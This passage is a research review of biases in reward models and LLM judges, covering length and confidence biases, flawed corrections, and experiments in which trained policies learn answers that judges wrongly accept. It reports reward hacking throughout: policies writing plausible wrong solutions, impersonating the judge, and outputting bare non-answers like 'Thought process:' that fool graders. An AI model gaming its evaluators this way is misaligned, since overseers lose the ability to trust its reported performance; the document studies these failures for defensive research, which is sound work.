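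The last bias is for or against the style of particular language models. The team measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the judge's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every judge had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Style therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in a judge's rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. If a judge favors the style of the policy's model family, it may overrate that policy's answers.

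Two Skywork judges of different sizes had the same training and come from the same model family. The 0.6B judge favored wrong suggestions in 43% of cases and the 8B judge in 24%. But the Allen Institute's 8B judge did so in 58%, so training matters at least as much as size.

### Biases that a linear correction can remove

Fein and colleagues call a bias simple if removing one direction from the judge's internal activity largely corrects it. They start from pairs of answers that differ in a single property, such as "The answer is 12" with and without a hedge. Subtracting the judge's average activity on one version from its average on the other gives a direction p, which they scale to length one. They then replace the activity h for every new answer with

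h − (p · h) p

In most reward models, the final score is a weighted sum of these activities, so the correction subtracts an amount proportional to how strongly the property registers in the judge and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

The corrections reduced the biases for length and uncertainty in the judges, and reduced the bias for answer order in three of them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the uncertainty correction. When the judges were used to pick the best of 64 answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on chat prompts, and a win rate adjusted for length rose for four of the five judges.

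The correction can also remove useful information. The team added a low, medium or high confidence rating to correct and incorrect answers, then measured the correlation between the rating the judge preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one 8B Skywork judge but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the other. A half-strength correction avoided the loss.

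Sycophancy and the preference for certain models' styles are complex biases. The team found no direction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Papadatos and Freedman's probe reduced sycophancy in feedback on poems, but such feedback shouldn't depend on the user's opinion. The audit measured judges and their selections, but the team did not train a policy against any of the judges.

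### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy while penalizing length. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the judge was the 8B Skywork model built on Llama, one of the five in the audit. Training used GRPO for 600 steps on chat prompts, with a KL weight of 0.02 (β = 50) and

reward = judge's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

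The experiments used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer adds 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

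Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the optimization pressure from length to confidence. Hedges take up tokens, and judges in the audit marked them down, so a policy that drops them avoids both penalties. But a shorter answer also leaves less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could lower accuracy on open-ended questions even if the judge didn't favor confidence. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and repeating it with a judge corrected for its bias against hedging would help to do so.

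The judge was larger than the policy and among the best available, so this failure can happen even with a strong judge. The audit suggests that this judge already overcorrected for length, at least in mathematics, so the penalty may have strengthened a preference for short answers instead of canceling one for long answers.

### How removing one preference strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues also work out the effect of a correction in an idealized case, where an answer's properties are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let y be the list of properties, measured from the starting policy's averages, let Σ be their covariance matrix, and let w be the reward's weights. The starting policy's density is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y). The ideal trained policy multiplies this by exp(β wᵀy), and completing the square gives a density proportional to

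exp(−½ (y − βΣw)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − βΣw))

The properties keep their original spread, but their averages move by

mean shift = β × Σ × w

This is the covariance formula from the first section, which in this special case is exact under any amount of pressure.

As a hypothetical example, let length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. The judge gives both a weight of 1, and a developer changes only the weight on length.

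| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original judge) | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75β |
| 0 (preference removed) | −0.5β | 1β |
| −2 (length penalized) | −2.5β | 2β |

With the original judge, the reward for length limits the increase in confidence, because longer answers tend to be less confident. Removing that reward doubles the increase, although the judge's reward for confidence is no higher than before. A length penalty of −2 doubles it again. Even the weight that keeps length constant makes the increase in confidence 50% larger.

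Removing the judge's preference for length can increase or reduce the shift in confidence, depending on how length and confidence are correlated. If longer answers tended to sound more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, removing the preference would reduce the shift from 1.5β to 1β. A developer therefore needs to know how the properties are correlated in the answers of the policy being trained.

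Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favor endorsement, but the GRPO runs showed no significant increase in sycophancy. A correlation in other models' answers isn't enough to predict the result of a particular run.

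### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained against the corrected judge with the policy that training against the original judge would have produced. They check whether true quality improves and whether the average of any other spurious property changes. A property is spurious if it gives no further information about an answer's quality once the prompt and the other properties are known.

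| True quality | No other spurious property changes | Another spurious property changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO runs with a length penalty are a case of harmful substitution. The taxonomy also allows for corrections that succeed or fail depending on the answers used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to people's ratings but fail when fitted to a language model's.

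A correction that works is labelled a contaminated success if it also changes another spurious property, even in a welcome way, such as by making the policy less overconfident. The taxonomy ignores shifts onto properties that carry some real information about quality, as length often does, because it doesn't count them as spurious.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected judge on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably show whether the correction removed the bias or only shifted it, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

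Their proof uses three properties, which can stand for length, confidence and substance. True quality is substance alone. The judge's score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. The three properties are uncorrelated in the benchmark's answers. Suppose developers use this judge to train four policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two properties in their answers. By the formula for the mean shift, removing length changes the average of each of those two properties by −β times its correlation with length.

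| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5β | +0.5β | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5β | −0.1β | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

(The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence for B and C. Confidence then falls instead of rising, but the outcomes have the same labels.)

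The benchmark contains the same answers, scores and true qualities in all four cases, so any test based on it gives the same result in each case. Adding more answers or measuring more properties doesn't help, because the outcome depends on correlations in a policy's answers, and the benchmark doesn't include that policy.

The theorem shows that a benchmark can mislead, but not how often it does. It also requires the benchmark's answers to come from a different source than the policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(βr) to estimate what training will do. The estimate is poor under heavy optimization pressure, when the trained policy mostly writes answers that the starting policy almost never wrote.

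Many benchmarks measure only how a judge ranks answers. If a correction halves every score difference, the rankings stay the same, but the optimal policy changes as if β had been doubled. GRPO's rescaling removes most of this effect. With other methods, a correction may appear to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the training.

### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to establish a successful mitigation. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only when the team retested the methods. Twelve others showed that the trained or selected answers improved, but didn't report enough about other properties to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in quality after optimization.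 None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Some of these corrections may still have worked as intended.

One method they retested was a calibration by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. With all chat prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n selection compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four recent judges favored shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On mathematics problems, all five judges favored longer answers after the correction, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

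The two correlations can differ because some questions need longer answers than others. If a judge gives higher scores on such questions, length and score are correlated across prompts even if the judge ignores length when comparing answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend then penalizes length where the judge had no bias. The probe correction by Fein and colleagues did better within prompts, but in the new tests it still lowered quality for one of the five judges.

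Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also model the shape of the bias instead of assuming it is linear. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the relation between length and score, and use that relation to separate length from the reward. With both DPO and best-of-n, using the corrected judge led to less wordy answers and a higher length-adjusted win rate. These results were measured on optimized answers, so they are better evidence than the judge's benchmark score. But a length-adjusted win rate doesn't measure whether the answers became more confident, and the graders may prefer confident answers too.

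### Measuring the trained policy's own answers

Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by training the policy once with the original judge and once with the corrected one, then measuring several properties of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the changes in quality and the other properties.

The recommended practice is to use the corrected judge for best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They should also report how much the judge's scores vary before and after the correction. They should not measure quality with a judge that has the same instructions as the training judge, because it could make the same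 errors.

If quality falls, repeating the test with weaker corrections can help find the reason. If quality improves at some intermediate strength, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, length probably carried real information about the answers.

These measurements can rule out substitution only among the listed properties. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as when a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. The method also needs a trustworthy measure of quality. The loss of accuracy in the GRPO experiment was detectable because TriviaQA has an answer key, but most of the chat prompts used in training don't have one.

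## Wrong answers that read well

Mathematics problems have answer keys, so a researcher can withhold the key from the judge during training and use it afterwards to count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. During training, the judge receives only the question and the policy's answer. It could solve the problem itself and compare results, but it can also reach a verdict just by reading the solution for errors. A reference-free judge that works this way measures how plausible an answer looks, and it accepts wrong answers that have no visible flaw.

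A stronger model's mistakes can be harder for a judge to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, without any training. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. Training against a judge favors consistent mistakes because the judge is more likely to reward them.

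### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without the answer key. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the policy's reasoning mode and asking for only an answer and a short explanation.

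Training raised the share of test answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The policy had therefore replaced errors that the judge rejected with errors that it accepted. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

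The judge was exactly as large as the policy, so Zhou also showed the answers to larger models and to models from other families.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

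Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the 14B model, so the policy was not just exploiting a quirk of its own judge. The panel's 55% comes from the run with the smallest effect; the average over three runs was 65%. But the panel already accepted 44% before training, so much of its failure comes from errors these judges shared from the start. If the three judges had made these mistakes independently, they would have all accepted the same wrong answer 47% of the time after training. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

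Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, every judge accepts more of them, and so does any panel in which an additional approval never causes a rejection. Using the panel as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and raised the acceptance rate of a 14B judge that took no part in training from 56% to 85%.

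When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### How far a judge can overrate a policy

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is a × t + (1 − a) × f. Subtracting the true accuracy gives

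gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

Since *f* is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. For a policy with 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, so the limit was 16 points, and the observed gap was 9. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 89%, the judge slightly underrated the policy.

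Zhou's largest gaps therefore depend on suppressing the model's reasoning. The same model working normally on the same kind of problem would show much smaller gaps. But a judge can be poor even when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap stayed small only because few answers were wrong.

Hard tasks can lower accuracy without any suppression. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its reasoning mode on, and about 30% of them passed the hidden tests. Choosing the best of 16 programs by the model's own verdict widened the gap from 20 points to 59, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

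### A judge that answers first

The GSM8K judge already had instructions to solve each problem independently, but its replies were limited to 256 tokens and gave the score before the explanation. Zhou added an instruction to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted only an exact match as acceptance. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

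A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge's error rate was about 7%, but its false-positive rate was 72%, so it wasn't working independently, even when instructed to recompute the answer. Zhou calls this anchoring, because seeing an answer biases the judge toward accepting it.

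Zhou also used a de-anchored judge as the reward. This judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned the reward only if the two answers matched. Across three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat. Extra computation may explain part of the benefit, since in the Gemma experiments the de-anchored judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

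The method requires answers that can be matched exactly and a judge that can solve the problems. On the programming task, having the judge sketch its own solution first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but increased a 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64. A cheap judge also limits what the policy can learn. If the policy solves a problem that the judge gets wrong, their answers don't match, so the correct solution gets no reward.

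Strong judges have the same problem on tasks they can't solve. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python functions and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. A search repeatedly kept the best two of eight programs, with half of each score coming from the judge and half from visible tests. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another were wrong but scored at least 0.8. When the judge solved the task first, no wrong program scored that high. On a task about parsing durations, solving first raised the number of high-scoring wrong programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. None of the 24 default judge setups Gozel checked in widely used evaluation toolkits made the judge commit to an answer first.

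### Eight judges and two policies

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang used separate models as judges and policies, and varied both. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges had 0.6B to 8B parameters. Wang ran 12 combinations of judge and policy two to four times each, and the judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of the combinations.

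Each judge read a problem and a solution, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward rose with the judge's preference for "yes" over "no". Training used GRPO for at least 150 steps with no KL penalty.

To count false positives, Wang needed a cutoff for acceptance, and set it in each cell at the score that 80% of the starting policy's correct answers reached. The fooled fraction then measures how much of the room for further false positives the policy has used up:

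fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

With the 7B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy, for example, the rate rose from 22% to 54%, an increase of 0.32 out of a possible 0.78, or 0.41. The onset measures how quickly the policy exploits the judge. It is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 (or 0.5, in a stricter version) and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, which measures how deeply the policy exploits the judge.

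Wang compared both with the judge's AUC (area under the curve) before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it measures only how well the judge ranks answers. The table lists the cells by AUC, with the onset at a fooled fraction of 0.3.

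| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
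| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |

Judges with a higher AUC generally had lower plateaus. The Spearman correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but the difference between the two OLMo judges was barely significant.

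Size predicted much less across families. With the same 0.5B policy, the three judges of 7B to 8B had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and the 7B OLMo judge did no better than the 3B Qwen judge. The most resistant judge came from the policy's own family. This is a little surprising, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found that judging generally works better across families than within one.

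Even the best judge missed simple errors. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct sum is 41, but the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the most common first error was a wrong plan for the solution (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). In nearly all cells, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than those that failed, so greater length does not explain why they passed.

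### What the policies learned instead

No cell improved the policy's accuracy by more than four points at any stage, and several reduced it substantially. The judge's approval rose with little or no initial gain in quality, unlike in the overoptimization Gao and colleagues studied.

To check whether the policies could learn in this training setup, Wang used the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress when trained against them. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weak evidence about those judges. Its drop to 2% under the 1B OLMo judge is still clear damage.

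A developer could easily have mistaken these runs for successes. The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 cells, in one from 51% to 74%. At step 50, Wang checked four of the cells with a rise. The policy picks its answers partly at random, and most of the improvement in those four came from it picking its most probable answers more often. Those answers had hardly become more accurate. The same thing happened early in training against the answer key.

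### The judge or the gap

Wang designed the experiment to compare whether the pace of exploitation depends on how good the judge is or on how capable it is relative to the policy. If relative capability sets the pace, a judge that works well today will become easier to fool as policies improve, so developers would have to replace it with each new generation.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, support the gap account, writing that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 66% of their competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. By 60% of the way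 through training, nearly all of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Wang, who used much smaller policies, found no such tricks in the answers they read.

In debate training, the policy also plays a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. The critic earns more reward when the judge rejects the solution. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key, and accuracy then stayed high for much longer. Debate lets a weak judge use some of the policy's ability. But the critic can exploit the judge too, and in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length, until the team limited its word count.

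Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, and the policy then exploited it faster. Both accounts predict this, because weakening the judge also widens the gap. The team never held the judge fixed while changing the policy's strength, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's weakness or the gap matters.

The gap account also has a theoretical version. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game in which each side has a skill rating, as in chess, and the difference in ratings determines the chance of success. They fitted the model to four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. These games test whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, but none involves training a policy against a judge.

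Wang's evidence against the gap account comes from two comparisons chosen before the relevant runs. Wang measured the capability gap as

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

A larger value means the judge is further ahead of the policy. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy (2.40) than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy (1.49). Under the gap account, the 3B judge should take at least as long to be fooled, but it was fooled 2.6 times sooner than the 7B judge at a fooled fraction of 0.3, and 3.5 times sooner at the originally chosen 0.5. In the other comparison, the 1.5B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 3B judge was of the 1.5B policy, but it was fooled 1.6 times sooner at 0.3 and 1.9 times sooner at 0.5.

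These results count against the simple gap account, in which only the capability gap matters, but they don't rule out that the gap matters too. With only two policies, the gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus one of two constants, so the data can barely separate it from AUC. AUC correlated more strongly than the gap with both the plateau (−0.69 vs. −0.30) and the onset (0.51 vs. 0.15). But the 95% intervals for the differences between these correlations reach zero, and they are probably too narrow because the cells share judges and policies.

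AUC also depends on the policy being judged. Wang paired four judges with both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.76 to 0.70. A better policy's mistakes are harder to separate from its correct answers, as Zhou and colleagues found on a larger scale. So the measure Wang uses for the judge account already includes part of what the gap account describes.

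The largest limitation is that the gap account is mainly about judges weaker than their policies, and only one cell had a judge smaller than its policy. In that cell, Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5B policy, but it solved 58.5% of the problems itself, almost as many as the policy's 61%. Onset came at step 18 with this judge and step 17 with the 1.5B Qwen judge. Both plateaus were close to 1, so a deeper effect could not have shown, and the smaller judge came from a different generation of Qwen models. Wang had stated in advance that this cell could not distinguish between the accounts. Comparisons of policy sizes under one judge, covered in an earlier section, don't settle the question either.

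Tests that involved no training suggest that both sides are partly right. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are better judges, especially on problems of medium difficulty. But when the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most errors. If the same holds during training, a judge's quality would matter a lot while the policy is weak and much less once the policy is strong. Wang's experiment covers only weak policies.

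A judge's ability also varies from task to task, so a general ranking of models can wrongly predict which will judge better. On Gozel's interval task, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller judge, let through 4 of 96 wrong programs with the ordinary judging prompt, while Claude Opus 4.8 let through at least 90. When Gozel asked both models to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in three of three attempts and Opus in one.

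Wang's correlation comes from general-purpose models prompted to judge, and it may not hold for models fine-tuned as judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that judges for mathematics were more accurate than rule-based answer checkers on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to train several policies, some much stronger than the judge, against judges from one family. They would also need to hide the answer key from the judge and choose problems hard enough that even the strongest policy makes mistakes.

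## Which accepted non-answers a policy finds first

The wrong answers in the previous section passed because they looked like real solutions and the judges weren't given the correct answer. Other judges are given the correct answer and only have to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Some of them still accept non-answers, such as a lone symbol, a stock opening phrase with nothing after it, a bare claim to be correct, or text written as an instruction to the grader.

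Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against a judge ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. By the end, 94% of the policy's answers were only the words "Thought process:", and the judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

The team then tried ten non-answers on a range of judges, and larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5B, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The 7B model accepted 13% of the non-answers on average, and the 72B model accepted 67%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question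 from the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51% to 5% on one benchmark but only from 62% to 50% on another.

### A more accurate judge that failed

A test like this measures what a judge accepts, but not what a policy will learn to write. In a puzzling example, *From Accuracy to Robustness* trained a 7B-parameter policy with 1.5B-parameter judges. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the judge saw only the answers that the program rejected. With an ordinary reasoning model as the judge, the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the program alone.

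The team then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, the judge recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training the policy against it, the reward it gave rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as graded by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had started to write single symbols or long strings of gibberish.

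The original judge had similar weaknesses. In a separate test, it accepted 24% of lone symbols and 21% of gibberish. The policy never exploited these weaknesses, and the team guesses that the policy was not strong enough to do so.

### Counting the rewards a pattern would earn

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a non-answer only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore combine the policy's propensity to write a pattern with the judge's false-positive rate on it:

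exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Multiplying a pattern's propensity by its false-positive rate and the number of answers sampled per step gives the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training. In a run that samples 256 answers per step, a pattern with a propensity of 3% and a false-positive rate of 60% is rewarded about 4.6 times per step. A pattern with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90% is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first pattern is rewarded twice as often, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

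To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and looked for 14 patterns of non-answer. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers matched any of them, so even a judge that accepted all 14 patterns would have rewarded them about 0.03 times per step.

The team therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with non-answers. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one starting policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for a third, and which policy got which share varied by pattern. This allowed the team to test the same judge on the same pattern at three different propensities.

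The seven judges had between 0.5B and 35B parameters, and four of them were the same size as the policy. Only the 0.5B judge was smaller than the policy. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the test problems, and no policy exploited it. The experiment therefore shows how a judge's particular errors affect training, but it includes no judge that was both smaller than its policy and easy to fool.

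### The first pattern to take hold

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three with a policy that had seen no non-answers in fine-tuning. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first.

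| Measurement before training | Runs in which it identified the first pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC in the previous section, is here the chance that an exploited pattern ranks as riskier than an unexploited one. It covers 24 of the runs. The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure, probably because it correctly rules out the many patterns a judge almost never accepts. It is much less useful for choosing among the patterns a judge does accept. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

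Predicting that less accurate judges are riskier scores 0.379, which is worse than guessing, so a developer can't rely on accuracy to rule out exploitation. The score doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because these runs included only four judges and accuracy can't distinguish between patterns under the same judge.

The seven judges included the two from the earlier puzzle. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92. The original judge's highest exposure exceeded that value in only one of its three runs, which was also the only run in which the policy exploited it.

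Averaging over many similar non-answers had also hidden a large difference between these judges in the earlier test. Their false-positive rates for lone symbols were 24% and 30%, but for one bracket, Lyu and colleagues measured 13% for the original judge and 63% for the fine-tuned one. A policy needs only one string that the judge often accepts, so the average can be misleading. This probably explains much of the original puzzle, although nobody measured the 7B policy's propensities in those runs.

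### Why overall accuracy can be misleading

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes. Whether wrong answers die out depends on

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports results consistent with this. In all three model families it tested, training with weak test suites did not amplify the incorrect programs that passed.

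The fine-tuned judge's accuracy implies a J of about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but the policy still exploited it. The theory assumes a judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This judge rejected nearly all ordinary mistakes but accepted a lone bracket more than half the time. The bracket barely affected J because the policy almost never wrote it before training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect answer checker for arithmetic and trained policies with 1.7B and 7B parameters against it. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policy learned to write code and then make up the code's output. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" only stopped accuracy from improving further, because the policy could add the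 word to a real solution.

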